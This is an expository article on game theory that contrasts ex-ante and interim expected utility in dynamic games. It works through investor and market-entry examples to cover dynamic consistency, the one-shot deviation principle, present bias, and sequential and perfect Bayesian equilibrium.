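# Ex-ante and interim expected utility in dynamic games

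## Valuing a strategy before play and after a signal

A dynamic game is a model of decision-makers who act over time and learn things as they do so. Examples include poker, a price war between two firms, and a negotiation in which the sides take turns making offers. Before play begins, a player can calculate a strategy's average utility over everything that might happen, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is for that player. This average is the strategy's ex-ante expected utility. After learning something, the player can calculate the same strategy's average utility over whatever is still possible. This is its interim expected utility, which many authors call conditional expected utility.

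Under the usual assumptions, maximising ex-ante expected utility and maximising interim expected utility lead to the same behaviour at every point that play can reach, and textbooks use the two interchangeably. Many of the best-known puzzles about rational choice over time arise when one of these assumptions fails. Identifying which one has failed requires slightly more precise definitions than "before" and "after".

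### Players, stages and signals

Myerson and Reny (2020), in *Perfect Conditional ε-Equilibria of Multi-Stage Games*, define a class of games that includes signalling games, contracts between an employer and an agent, repeated games with a fixed end, and games like chess in which everybody sees every move. They allow infinitely many signals and actions. If there are only finitely many, sums replace the integrals and the definitions become short.

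The game has a finite set of players and a finite number of stages, t = 1, 2, …, T. An extra participant, nature, has no preferences and picks "states" at random. The probabilities of those states are part of the rules and may depend on everything that has happened so far. At each stage, every player privately receives a signal and then chooses an action, while nature picks a state. Although these choices are simultaneous within a stage, the setup also covers games where players take turns, since a player whose turn has not come can have a single available action, such as "wait".

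A history is the full list of actions and states before a given stage. A signal is what one player learns about the history. It may be a hand of cards, a rival's raise, both, or nothing. At stage 1 there is no history, so the signal is blank. A player cannot distinguish between histories that give them the same signal. Myerson and Reny assume perfect recall, meaning that a player never forgets earlier signals or their own earlier actions.

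After the last stage, the complete list of actions and states forms an outcome a, and each player i receives a payoff uᵢ(a). Payoffs are assigned to whole outcomes, not to single stages, so uᵢ(a) already includes any cost that player i incurred at stage 1.

A strategy is a rule that gives a player's action, or probabilities over actions, for every signal at every stage. Here bᵢ denotes player i's strategy and b denotes the strategies of all players together. A strategy covers even signals the player does not expect. For example, a firm's strategy has to specify a reply to a price cut even if the firm is quite sure no rival will make one, and other players may consider that reply when they decide whether to cut.

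### The two formulas

Once everyone has a strategy, each outcome has a definite probability. To find it, multiply together, stage by stage, the probability of nature's state and the probability with which each player's strategy selects that player's action after the signal received. Call the product P(a|b). Ex-ante expected utility is then

Uᵢ(b) = Σ P(a|b) · uᵢ(a),

where the sum runs over all outcomes.

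Nash equilibrium, the central solution concept of game theory, is defined in terms of ex-ante expected utility. It is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing their own strategy while the others keep theirs. In symbols, Uᵢ(b) ≥ Uᵢ(cᵢ, b₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative strategy cᵢ, where b₋ᵢ stands for the strategies of everyone except i. Each player compares whole strategies once, before any signal has arrived. The definition does not directly address what a player would want to do after receiving a particular signal.

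For that question, let Z be a signal that player i might receive at some stage, or a set of such signals. Its reach probability, P(Z|b), is the total probability of the outcomes in which player i's signal at that stage falls in Z. Now drop every outcome that Z rules out, and divide the probabilities of the remaining ones by P(Z|b) so that they again add up to one. This is Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise probabilities on new evidence. The result is a conditional probability P(a|Z,b) for each outcome, and the interim expected utility is the same sum as before with these probabilities in it:

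Uᵢ(b|Z) = Σ P(a|Z,b) · uᵢ(a).

Myerson and Reny define this quantity only when P(Z|b) is greater than zero, because otherwise the formula would divide by zero. A signal that the strategies never produce has to be handled differently.

A player who has just received a signal is uncertain about both which history led to it and what will happen next. The player's belief assigns a probability to each possible history, and each history has an expected payoff from that point on. Interim expected utility is the average of these payoffs, weighted by the belief. Myerson and Reny note that the expected payoff from a known history does not depend on the strategies for earlier stages. Earlier play therefore affects the interim valuation only through the belief. For example, when a poker player faces a raise, how the rival bets with strong and weak hands determines how likely the rival is to have a strong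 hand now. Given that probability, the rest of the calculation concerns only what happens next.

A player who reconsiders a strategy at a signal can choose only the rest of it, because the player has already taken the earlier actions. The player therefore compares continuations, meaning the parts of a strategy that apply from that stage onward.

### An investor with one report

In a game with one player besides nature, an investor can put money into a project that is good or bad with equal probability. Investing pays +10 if the project is good and −20 if it is bad, and declining pays 0. Before deciding, the investor reads a report that rates the project high or low. The report rates 80% of good projects high and 80% of bad ones low.

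At stage 1 nature draws the project's quality and the report's rating, with four possible combinations, and the investor waits. At stage 2 the investor sees the rating but not the quality, and acts.

| Project | Report | Probability | Payoff from investing |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | high | 0.4 | +10 |
| bad | high | 0.1 | −20 |
| good | low | 0.1 | +10 |
| bad | low | 0.4 | −20 |

Ex ante, the investor values the plan "invest only after a high report" by weighting its payoff in every row of the table by that row's probability. The plan yields 10 with probability 0.4, −20 with probability 0.1, and 0 in the two rows with a low report. Its ex-ante expected utility is 0.4 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 2.

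After a high report, only the first two rows remain possible. Their total probability, 0.5, is the reach probability of the high signal, and dividing 0.4 and 0.1 by it gives 0.8 and 0.2. The investor therefore believes that the project is good with probability 0.8, and investing is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. After a low report, the investor believes that the project is good with probability 0.2, and investing is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 20 = −14. Declining is worth 0 in both cases.

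The plan declines after a low report, so its interim utility there is 0. The figure −14 is the interim utility of a different continuation, which the investor could still choose but has no reason to prefer. Averaging the plan's two interim utilities, weighted by the reach probabilities, gives its ex-ante utility, 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.

The other three plans without randomisation are always investing, worth −5 ex ante; never investing, worth 0; and investing only after a low report, worth −7. An investor may also randomise, investing with probability q after a high report and r after a low one, which is worth 2q − 7r ex ante. The best choice is q = 1 and r = 0. An investor who waited for the report would choose the same, since investing is worth 4 after a high report and −14 after a low one, while not investing is worth 0.

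### Ex ante, interim, ex post

The third stage at which to judge a plan is ex post, after all uncertainty is resolved. With probability 0.1 the investor reads a high report, invests in a bad project and loses 20, and ex post would rather have declined. The plan was still the best available given the investor's information. An investor who could see the project's quality directly would invest only in good projects and earn 5 on average. The report raises the investor's expected payoff from 0 to 2, which is two fifths of the gain from full information.

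These three moments became standard through the study of games in which players do not know each other's circumstances. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, Harsanyi (1967) considered two firms that compete on price, neither of which knows the other's costs or financial resources. Each firm has to guess the other's payoffs, then the other's guess about its own payoffs, and so on. Harsanyi avoided this endless sequence by adding a lottery at the start of the game. Nature draws a "type" for each player, consisting of everything the player privately knows, from a probability distribution that all players know. Each player then learns only their own type, which is the first informative signal they receive.

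The analysis here relies heavily on the common prior, the assumption that all players start from the same distribution. Brown University's lecture notes *Bayesian Games* (2025) call it a strong assumption. Under it, two players' beliefs can differ only because they have learned different things.

Harsanyi had both valuations, which he called the unconditional and conditional payoff expectations, and held that players choose by the conditional one because they already know their own type. The ex-ante moment seemed somewhat fictional to Harsanyi, since taken literally it requires a firm to exist for a while without knowing its own costs. Reinhard Selten, another founder of modern game theory, suggested a version that avoids this by making each type a separate player, so that the low-cost firm and the high-cost firm each choose only for themselves. The sequel, *Games with Incomplete Information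 Played by “Bayesian” Players Part II*, objects more specifically that a table of ex-ante payoffs represents players who commit themselves before they know their types, whereas the real players commit later.

One reason to keep the ex-ante valuation is that finding an equilibrium requires it. In *Multiagent Systems*, Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009) give a game in which each of two players has two types. Against one particular strategy of the opponent, the first player's best plan is worth 1.7 ex ante. Its value rises to 2.25 if the player learns they are of their first type, which has probability 0.4, and falls to about 1.33 if they are of the other type. The plan is the best reply in either case. But Shoham and Leyton-Brown warn against making a table of payoffs conditional on the first type and looking for Nash equilibria in it, because the opponent does not know that the first player has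 this type and would get different numbers after conditioning on their own. Only the ex-ante table is common to both players, although each acts after learning their own type.

The timing of evaluation also matters for groups. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, distinguish six concepts of efficiency, which differ in when they evaluate people's welfare and whether they account for people's incentives to misreport what they know. In one of their examples, everyone concerned may reject a decision rule that is efficient given those incentives.

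Harsanyi's games have one interim moment, just after the players learn their types. A longer game has many, because each signal at each stage creates a new one. A player will willingly carry out a strategy that maximises Uᵢ(b) only if it remains optimal when the player reconsiders it at each of these moments.

A strategy that is optimal before play may not remain optimal after a signal. Liu (2026), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by Risk-Revising Players*, observes that risk-neutral players, who maximise expected value, can make a plan beforehand and still find it optimal after the uncertainty resolves, while players with other attitudes to risk may find that their preferences have changed. Threats raise a different difficulty, because a player can gain from planning a reply that they would not want to give when the time came. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability*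 (2025) describes such plans as "optimal today, but suboptimal tomorrow". The question is therefore when a strategy that maximises U(b), chosen once before play, differs from the one a player would construct by maximising U(b|Z) at each signal.

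## An investment with two signals, where both valuations agree

The investor with one report had only one decision to make, so there was little opportunity for a plan to stop being optimal. Now suppose a second report arrives after the investor has put in the money. Like the first, it rates 80% of good projects high and 80% of bad ones low. The two reports are independent given the project's quality, so an investor who already knew the quality would learn nothing about one rating from the other.

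The game has three stages. At stage 1, nature draws the quality and the ratings. At stage 2, the investor reads the first report and invests or declines. At stage 3, the investor reads the second report and, if in the project, stays or exits. Staying yields +10 or −20, as before, and exiting leaves the investor with −2. An investor who declined gets 0.

### Solving from the end

The last decision is the easiest, because nothing follows it. If the investor believes the project is good with probability p, staying is worth 10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20. This exceeds −2 when p is above 0.6.

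A good project gets two high ratings with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and a bad one with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The two kinds are equally likely, so two high ratings occur with probability 0.32 + 0.02 = 0.34. After two high ratings, p is therefore 0.32/0.34, or about 0.94. The same method gives p for the other pairs of ratings.

| First report, second report | Probability | Belief that the project is good | Staying | Exiting |
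|---|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | 0.34 | 0.94 | 8.24 | −2 |
| high, low | 0.16 | 0.50 | −5 | −2 |
| low, high | 0.16 | 0.50 | −5 | −2 |
| low, low | 0.34 | 0.06 | −18.24 | −2 |

An investor who is in the project should therefore stay after high-high and exit after every other pair. At stage 2, if the first rating is high, the second is high with probability 0.34/0.5 = 0.68. Investing is then worth 0.68 × 8.24 − 0.32 × 2 = 4.96, so the investor should invest. If the first rating is low, the investor would exit whatever the second rating was, so investing would lose 2 for certain and declining is better.

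The resulting plan is to invest only after a first high rating and to exit if the second is low. Its interim utility is 4.96 after a first high rating and 0 after a first low one, so its ex-ante expected utility is 0.5 × 4.96 = 2.48. Weighting each outcome by its ex-ante probability gives the same figure. The plan earns 10 with probability 0.32, loses 20 with probability 0.02 and loses 2 with probability 0.16, for 3.2 − 0.4 − 0.32 = 2.48.

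The plan "invest after a first high rating and always stay" ignores the second report, so it is worth 2, the same as the one-report plan. It differs from the plan worth 2.48 only after a high rating followed by a low one, where staying yields −5 and exiting yields −2. That pair of ratings has probability 0.16, so the ex-ante gap between the plans is 3 × 0.16 = 0.48. An investor comparing complete plans before any report arrives would reject always staying by 0.48, and an investor who has seen a high and then a low rating would reject it by 3.

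### Why the valuations agree in general

The arithmetic works because ex-ante utility is an average of interim utilities. Let z stand for a signal that player i might receive at stage t. For any stage,

Uᵢ(b) = Σ P(z|b) · Uᵢ(b|z),

where the sum runs over the signals at that stage that have positive probability under the strategies b.

The proof only rearranges a sum. Every outcome gives player i exactly one signal at stage t, so we can group the outcomes by signal. By Bayes' rule, an outcome a in the group of z has probability P(z|b) · P(a|z,b). Factoring P(z|b) out of each group's sum leaves Σ P(a|z,b) · uᵢ(a), which is Uᵢ(b|z). Signals with probability zero contribute nothing. For the investor, the stage-2 version is 0.5 × 4.96 + 0.5 × 0, and the stage-3 version is 0.34 × 8.24 − 0.16 × 2 + 0.5 × 0. Both equal 2.48.

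The textbook draft *Sequential Games* (2026) contains the same calculation for signalling games, in which an informed player moves first and an uninformed one observes the move and responds. The responder's ex-ante utility is a sum with one term for each move they might see, weighted by that move's probability. Maximising the sum therefore means maximising every term whose weight is positive.

More generally, with the other players' strategies held fixed, a strategy maximises ex-ante expected utility if and only if its continuation maximises interim expected utility at every signal that occurs with positive probability.

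Suppose first that a strategy bᵢ fails the interim test, because at some signal z with positive probability another continuation cᵢ does better. Build a new strategy that follows bᵢ everywhere except at z and at the signals that come after it, where it follows cᵢ. Nothing has changed before z, so z is exactly as likely as it was, and every other signal at that stage keeps both its probability and its interim utility. Subtracting one weighted sum from the other leaves a single term:

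Uᵢ(new strategy) − Uᵢ(old strategy) = P(z|b) · [Uᵢ(cᵢ, b₋ᵢ|z) − Uᵢ(b|z)].

Both factors are positive, so bᵢ was not the best strategy ex ante. In the investor's case the right-hand side is 0.16 × 3.

Perfect recall ensures that the player can carry out the new strategy. A strategy can respond only to signals, so the player must be able to tell at every later stage whether z occurred.

Conversely, a strategy that is optimal at every signal that can occur is optimal ex ante, because the blank signal at stage 1 has probability one and its interim utility is the ex-ante utility. The result also holds without counting the blank signal. The investor has no choice to make at stage 1, so the two possible first ratings are equally likely under every plan. The value of any plan is then an average, with the same weights, of its values after each rating. If a plan is the best available after both ratings,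 no other plan can have a higher average.

A player who does act early has to check the early signals as well. An investor who never invests has no decision left at stage 3, so the investor cannot make a mistake there. The plan is still worth 0 instead of 2.48, because the investor makes a mistake at stage 2, after a first high rating.

In *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*, Siniscalchi (2010) calls the property that the theorem establishes "dynamic consistency". A course of action that is optimal at one decision point is also optimal when judged from any earlier one, and the reverse holds if the later point has positive probability from the earlier one. Siniscalchi derives the property from Bayesian updating and unchanging risk preferences.

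### Choices at signals the plan avoids

The investor has six binary decisions: whether to invest after each first rating, and whether to stay after each of the four pairs. That makes 2⁶ = 64 complete strategies, and four of them are worth 2.48. All four invest after a first high rating, stay after high-high, exit after high-low and decline after a first low rating. They differ in whether the investor would stay after low-high or low-low, having invested against the plan.

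Those two choices don't affect ex-ante utility, because the investor's own refusal to invest keeps the situations from arising. Still, an investor who had somehow put money in after a low rating should exit, and only one of the four strategies has the investor exit in both situations. *Sequential Games* therefore distinguishes two standards. A "weakly sequentially optimal" strategy has to be optimal only at the points that the player's own plan does not rule out, while a "sequentially optimal" one has to be optimal everywhere. The difference is harmless in a decision problem with one person, because, as the textbook proves, for every weakly sequentially optimal strategy there is a sequentially optimal one that leads to the same behaviour.

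Replies to other players' unexpected moves are a different matter, since a rival may base a decision on them.

### The one-shot deviation principle

Comparing 64 strategies by hand is tedious, and 20 binary decisions would give more than a million. Backward calculation avoided this by treating one decision at a time. The one-shot deviation principle guarantees that the resulting strategy is optimal.

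A one-shot deviation changes the action at a single signal and keeps the rest of the strategy. The one-shot deviation principle applies to finite games with perfect recall in which a player's beliefs at successive signals are related by Bayes' rule. In these games, if no one-shot deviation raises a player's interim utility at the signal where it takes place, then no change of continuation raises the player's interim utility at any signal. The converse holds because a one-shot deviation is itself a change of continuation.

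Ray, in *More on The One-Shot Deviation Principle*, traces the principle to David Blackwell's 1965 work on dynamic programming. It carries over to games because a player can treat the other players' fixed strategies as moves of nature, and so faces a single-person decision problem.

To prove the principle, work backwards as the investor did. At the last stage a continuation is just one action, so a strategy that passes the one-shot test is optimal there. Now suppose that a strategy b passes the test everywhere and is already known to be optimal at every signal after stage t. Take any signal z at stage t and any rival continuation c. Let x be the action that c selects at z, and let P(z′|z,x) be the probability that the player's next signal is z′. Leaving out the subscript for the player,

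U(c|z) = Σ P(z′|z,x) · U(c|z′) ≤ Σ P(z′|z,x) · U(b|z′) ≤ U(b|z).

The equality follows from applying the earlier weighted sum from z onward. The middle sum is at least as large as the left one because b is optimal at every later signal. The middle sum is also the value of playing x now and following b afterwards. By assumption this one-shot deviation gains nothing, so the middle sum cannot exceed U(b|z). If c randomises at z, the argument applies to each action it might select. So b is optimal at stage t too, and repeating the step proves optimality back to stage 1.

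*Sequential Games* splits this proof into two parts. The first shows that passing the one-shot test is equivalent to solving backwards, which the textbook calls folding back. The second shows that solving backwards is equivalent to having an optimal continuation everywhere. Battigalli (2026), in *Rational Planning in Multistage Games*, calls the first part the Folding-Back Principle and the second the Optimality Principle.

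The one-shot test has to cover every signal, including those the strategy avoids. For example, an investor might plan never to invest and, if ever in the project, always to exit. Changing only the decision after a first high rating does not help, because the investor would then exit and lose 2. Declining after a low rating is right in any case. The plan therefore passes the test at both signals it reaches where the investor has a decision, yet it is 2.48 short of the optimum. It fails at high-high, which it never reaches, because exiting there yields −2 and staying yields 8.24. Once the investor corrects that choice, investing after a first high rating becomes attractive.

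Testing a strategy at signals it avoids requires beliefs at those signals. The equality in the proof, which writes the interim utility at z as an average of later interim utilities, holds only if the player's belief at each later signal follows from the belief at z by Bayes' rule. Suppose an investor thinks the project is good with probability 0.8 when deciding whether to buy, but with probability 0.2 after buying, despite receiving no further news. Staying then looks worth −14, so the investor would exit. Anticipating the exit, the investor expects to lose 2 by buying and declines. The investor cannot do better by changing either decision alone, yet when deciding whether to buy, the investor values "invest and stay" at 4.

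Hendon, Jacobsen and Sloth (1996), in *The One-Shot-Deviation Principle for Sequential Rationality*, proved the principle under a weak condition on beliefs that Perea (2002), in *A Note on the One-Deviation Property in Extensive Form Games*, calls pre-consistency. Perea weakened this further to updating consistency, which is both sufficient and necessary for the principle to hold whatever the payoffs. If a player's beliefs violate updating consistency, then for some payoffs there is a strategy that no one-shot deviation improves, but that changing several actions together does. The buyer who changes their mind for no reason is an example.

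Games without a last stage need a separate argument, because there is nowhere to begin the backward calculation. Suppose a player can stop or continue at every stage, forever. Stopping at any time gives a payoff of 0, and never stopping gives 1. The strategy "always stop" passes every one-shot test, since continuing once and then stopping still gives 0, but never stopping is better. *Sequential Games* excludes such cases by requiring continuity at infinity, which means that the distant future has little effect on the total payoff. Bounded payoffs with ordinary discounting satisfy this condition. Under it, a player with a profitable infinite deviation could cut it off at a late enough stage and keep most of the gain. The resulting finite deviation would also be profitable, which the backward argument has already ruled out. For large games in which everyone sees each move, Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger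 (2015) establish the one-shot deviation principle when payoffs are continuous at infinity, or when each player moves only finitely often.

### What the proofs assumed

The agreement between the two valuations depends on six assumptions. The one-shot deviation principle requires all of them except positive reach probability.

- The player has one utility function throughout. The numbers uᵢ(a) are the same in the ex-ante sum and in every interim sum, so one can be an average of the others.
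- The player has one probability distribution and updates it by Bayes' rule. Without this step P(a|b) does not factor into P(z|b) · P(a|z,b). A player facing ambiguity, who has no single distribution to begin with, falls outside the argument.
- The player maximises expected utility. Payoffs at signals other than z enter the total as separate terms, so they cancel when the player compares two plans that differ only after z.
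- The player has perfect recall, which makes the new strategy in the proof feasible.
- The signal has positive reach probability. If P(z|b) = 0, even a very large mistake at z has no ex-ante cost. The one-shot deviation principle does without this assumption because it compares interim utilities only, and it applies even at signals that the strategies never produce, provided that the player has beliefs there.
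- The other players' strategies stay fixed. If others could see the plan and respond to it, as happens under commitment, a new continuation after z could change what they do before z, and therefore how likely z is.

In *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) point out another consequence of perfect recall. We can model a player at a signal as free to revise the whole remaining plan, or as controlling only the immediate action and taking later actions as given. By the one-shot deviation principle, both models lead to the same behaviour when the player has perfect recall, so theorists rarely need to choose between them. The choice does affect behaviour when recall is imperfect.

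### When tastes change

The assumption of one utility function can fail even without uncertainty. Suppose a task gives someone a utility of −6 on the day they do it and 8 on the following day. The person gives full weight to the present and half weight to every later day, a pattern psychologists and economists call present bias.

On Monday the person considers doing the task on Tuesday. Both the cost and the benefit are in the future, so both are halved. The task is worth ½ × (−6) + ½ × 8 = 1, and the person decides to do it. On Tuesday the cost is immediate and only the benefit is halved, so the task is worth −6 + ½ × 8 = −2 and the person doesn't do it. If the same opportunity returns every day, the person will always intend to do the task tomorrow and will never do it.

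No news arrived between Monday and Tuesday, and the person forgot nothing. Tuesday was certain to come, so its reach probability is one. Only the first assumption on the list fails. Monday's utility weights the cost and the benefit equally, while Tuesday's gives the cost twice the weight, so Monday's valuation is not an average of Tuesday's valuations.

Discounting alone does not cause the reversal. A person who halves a payoff once for each day of delay values the task on Monday at ½ × (−6) + ¼ × 8 = −1 and on Tuesday at −2, and rejects it both times. Monday's value is half of Tuesday's whatever the cost and benefit are, so the two always have the same sign.

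The economist Robert Strotz gave a general explanation in 1955. Unless people discount at a constant rate, when they reconsider a plan they will judge the rest of it by different weights from those they used to choose it. Strotz compared such a person to a succession of different people, writing in a line that Siniscalchi quotes that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals".

Strotz proposes consistent planning for someone who cannot bind themselves in advance. At each date, the person picks the best plan "among those that [s]he will actually follow". The person again calculates backward, but evaluates each decision with the utility function they will have when they make it. In the example, the person works out on Monday that they will not do the task on Tuesday, so the only plan they will follow is to leave it undone, which is worth 0.

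The difference affects behavior if the person must pay a fee of 0.5 on Monday to be allowed to do the task on Tuesday. Someone who trusts their Monday intentions expects a net gain of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and pays, but then skips the task and is 0.5 worse off. A consistent planner does not pay, which is better than paying and skipping the task but, by Monday's valuation, worse than paying and doing it. A person who could agree on Monday to forfeit more than 2 for skipping the task would agree and then do the task.

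If the benefit were 12, the person would be indifferent on Tuesday, since −6 + 6 = 0, while on Monday the task would be worth 3. Consistent planning breaks the tie in favour of what the person prefers on Monday, so the person can count on doing the task.

A consistent planner's plan passes a one-shot test at every date under that date's utility, but it may not be the best plan under Monday's utility. The proof of the one-shot deviation principle fails here because its first equality requires the same utility function on both sides.

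Economists disagree about what consistent planning describes. Many treat it as the solution of a game among a person's "multiple selves", one for each date. According to Siniscalchi, Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer object that this abandons the individual as the decision maker in economics. Evidence is also a problem, because the account relies on the person correctly predicting their own later choices, and nobody can observe such a prediction directly.

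Siniscalchi looks only at the choices the person makes at the start, between whole decision problems. On Monday, the person in the example prefers a Tuesday on which they can only do the task to one on which they can also skip it. They are indifferent, however, between having both options and being able only to skip. Together, these preferences imply that the person places no value on the option of doing the task when they can also skip it, although they would like to be made to do it. The natural explanation is that they expect to skip. Siniscalchi proves that such conditions on initial preferences, with some auxiliary assumptions, are enough to derive consistent planning without dividing the person into several selves.

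## A threat against entry, where the signal never arrives

The two valuations are certain to agree only at signals reached with positive probability. In a game with several players, one player's planned reply to a signal can prevent the signal from occurring. In the standard example, one firm, the entrant, decides whether to enter a market that another firm, the incumbent, has to itself. If the entrant enters, the incumbent sees this and either accommodates by sharing the market or fights, for example by starting a price war.

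| Outcome | Entrant | Incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0 | 2 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent accommodates | 1 | 1 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent fights | −1 | −1 |

"Stay out" and "fight if the entrant enters" form a Nash equilibrium. The entrant would get −1 by entering against an incumbent that will fight, so it stays out. The incumbent gets 2 whatever it has planned if the entrant stays out, so no other plan does better. But if the entrant did enter, the incumbent would get −1 by fighting and 1 by accommodating.

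Let e be the probability that the entrant enters. The incumbent's two plans differ only after entry, so subtracting one ex-ante utility from the other leaves a single term, as it did for the investor:

U(accommodate) − U(fight) = e × [1 − (−1)] = 2e.

If e is 0.01, planning to fight lowers the incumbent's ex-ante expected payoff by 0.02, so the incumbent should drop the plan. The incumbent should also drop it for any other positive e. At e = 0 the loss is zero, and even a plan to burn down its own factory after entry would pass the ex-ante test.

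At e = 0 the formula for interim expected utility is undefined, but the incumbent does not need it in this game. Entry can happen in only one way, so an incumbent that sees it knows the whole history and can compare the payoffs 1 and −1 directly. Selten's subgame-perfect equilibrium generalizes this reasoning by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, that is, every part of the game that begins from a history all the players know. Milchtaich's *Agnostic Sequential Rationality* (2026) explains that this excludes non-credible threats, which a rational player would not carry out because doing so would harm them.

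In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, the entrant enters because the incumbent would accommodate. The incumbent gets 1, but it would deter entry and get 2 if it could visibly commit to fighting before the entrant decides.

### Two ways to enter

Now suppose the entrant can enter in either of two modes, A or B. The incumbent sees that the entrant has entered but not how. It prefers to accommodate A and fight B. Staying out still gives the entrant 0 and the incumbent 2.

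| Entrant's choice | Incumbent accommodates | Incumbent fights |
|---|---|---|
| Mode A | (2, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Mode B | (1, 0) | (−1, 1) |

The entrant's payoff comes first in each pair. Let p be the probability the incumbent assigns, on seeing entry, to the entrant having used mode B. The incumbent's expected payoff is 1 − p from accommodating and p from fighting, so fighting is optimal if and only if p is at least ½.

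If the entrant chooses A with probability a and B with probability b, planning to fight is worth b − a more ex ante than planning to accommodate. Bayes' rule gives the probability of B after entry as p = b/(a + b). When the entrant is certain to stay out, a and b are both zero. The two plans then have equal ex-ante utility and the formula for p becomes 0/0, so neither determines p.

Let f be the probability that the incumbent fights. Mode A is worth 2 − 3f to the entrant and mode B is worth 1 − 2f, so the entrant stays out when f is at least ⅔. There are therefore two kinds of Nash equilibrium. In one, the entrant chooses A and the incumbent accommodates. In the other, the entrant stays out because the incumbent would fight with probability ⅔ or more.

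Both equilibria are subgame perfect. After entry, the incumbent does not know which history it is in, so no subgame begins there and the only subgame is the whole game. Whether the threat to fight is credible depends on the incumbent's belief about which history occurred, and the strategies do not determine that belief.

### Assessments and consistent beliefs

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, made beliefs part of the solution. Their basic object is a pair (μ, b), which the literature calls an assessment. As before, b contains everyone's strategies, while μ gives a belief for every signal that any player might receive, including signals that never arrive under b. The probability that a player who receives signal z assigns to the history h is μ(h|z). In the two-mode game, the assessment "stay out; fight; p = 0.8" specifies what each firm does and what the incumbent would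 believe after entry.

An assessment must pass two tests. One is sequential rationality. Let Vᵢ(b|h) be player i's expected payoff when play has reached history h and everyone follows b from there. At every signal z of every player i, and for every alternative strategy cᵢ,

Σ μ(h|z) · Vᵢ(b|h) ≥ Σ μ(h|z) · Vᵢ(cᵢ, b₋ᵢ|h),

where the sums run over the histories that could have produced z. Both sides are interim expected utilities, with μ supplying the weights that Bayes' rule supplied before. They are well defined even if z has reach probability zero. "Stay out; fight; p = 0.8" passes, since fighting is worth 0.8 to the incumbent after entry and accommodating is worth 0.2.

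The other test is consistency, which links the beliefs to the strategies. It has three steps.

1. Take a sequence of strategies b¹, b², b³ and so on, each of which gives every available action positive probability at every signal. Game theorists call such strategies completely mixed.
2. Every signal now has positive reach probability, so apply Bayes' rule everywhere. This gives beliefs μ¹, μ², μ³ and so on.
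3. Choose the sequence so that the strategies converge to b. If the beliefs converge to μ, the assessment (μ, b) is consistent.

A sequential equilibrium is an assessment that is both sequentially rational and consistent. Every finite game with perfect recall has at least one.

In the simple entry game, consistency does not restrict beliefs after entry, because only one history involves entry. In the two-mode game, every belief is consistent with staying out. If the entrant's kth strategy chooses A with probability 0.2/k and B with probability 0.8/k, the strategies converge to staying out, and Bayes' rule gives p = 0.8 at every step. Replacing 0.8 with any other q strictly between 0 and 1, and 0.2 with 1 − q, gives p = q. Probabilities of 1/k for A and 1/k² for B give p = 0 in the limit, and swapping them gives p = 1. The threat to fight therefore survives as part of a sequential equilibrium.

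Milchtaich objects to this freedom to choose beliefs. Game theorists often interpret an equilibrium as a convention that enforces itself, because nobody gains by departing from it. A belief at a signal that never arrives does not enforce itself in this way, yet the theorist may choose it almost as freely as a strategy. The incumbent's reply then rests on a belief chosen to justify that reply.

The sequence in the definition serves only to generate beliefs, so the strategies along it need not be sensible. Selten's perfect equilibrium (1975) is stricter. *A general definition of perfect equilibrium* (Flesch, Kops and colleagues, 2025) describes it as robustness to opponents' small mistakes. Some sequence of completely mixed strategies must converge to the equilibrium, and so must a sequence of best replies to those strategies. This removes the threat from the simple entry game without mentioning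 beliefs, because entry then has some positive probability e and fighting lowers the incumbent's expected payoff by 2e. But the threat survives in the two-mode game. If the entrant's mistakes are mostly B, fighting is the incumbent's best reply, and staying out is the best reply to an incumbent that almost always fights. Myerson and Reny show that sequential equilibrium can also be defined without beliefs, by requiring the completely mixed strategies themselves to be nearly optimal after every signal.

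### Perfect Bayesian equilibrium

Economists rarely use sequential equilibrium in applied work, according to Watson's *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* (2025). Constructing the sequences can be laborious, and Kreps and Wilson's definition does not cover games with infinitely many actions. Economists usually use perfect Bayesian equilibrium instead, which combines sequential rationality with Bayes' rule "where applicable". Watson points out that many articles leave this phrase undefined.

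The weakest version, weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium, applies Bayes' rule only at signals with positive reach probability and allows any belief elsewhere. Suppose we split the entrant's move in two, so that it first decides whether to enter and then, if it enters, chooses A or B. The incumbent still does not see the mode. The entrant's strategy is to stay out, but to choose A if it enters. The incumbent fights entry because it is certain that the entrant chose B. Fighting is optimal given that belief, and A is an optimal choice after entry because the entrant loses 1 in either mode when the incumbent fights. The assessment is therefore a weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium, although the incumbent's belief contradicts the entrant's own strategy.

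Consistency rules that belief out. If the entrant enters with probability 1/k and then chooses B with probability 1/k, Bayes' rule gives p = 1/k, which goes to 0 as k grows. p also goes to 0 along any other sequence that converges to the entrant's strategy, so the incumbent must expect A and accommodate. The assessment also fails subgame perfection, because splitting the move creates a subgame after entry, where fighting is not a best reply to A.

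Subgame perfection is weaker than consistency, however, as an example from *Conditional Probability Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* (Merotto and Wolitzky, 2026) shows. Three firms, A, B and C, each decide whether to invest. A firm earns the number of firms investing minus 3/2 if it invests, and 0 if it doesn't. A and B choose simultaneously, then C sees B's choice but not A's. In equilibrium all three invest and earn 3/2 each.

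Suppose C sees that B has not invested. By investing, C would earn ½ if A has invested and lose ½ if A has not, so C should invest if it thinks A invested with probability at least ½. This signal has reach probability zero, so Bayes' rule alone permits any belief, but consistency permits only one. Along any sequence of completely mixed strategies, A and B randomise independently, so B's failure to invest carries no information about A. The probability that A invested converges to 1, so C must invest.

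Merotto and Wolitzky question whether C should have to think this way, since C might reasonably suspect that a shock has hit both A and B. Kreps and Wilson's definition rules out this suspicion by treating unexpected actions by different players as independent, an assumption whose motivation Merotto and Wolitzky find unclear. Their own solution concept allows players to believe that past deviations were correlated, but it still requires all beliefs to come from a single system of conditional probabilities linked by Bayes' rule.

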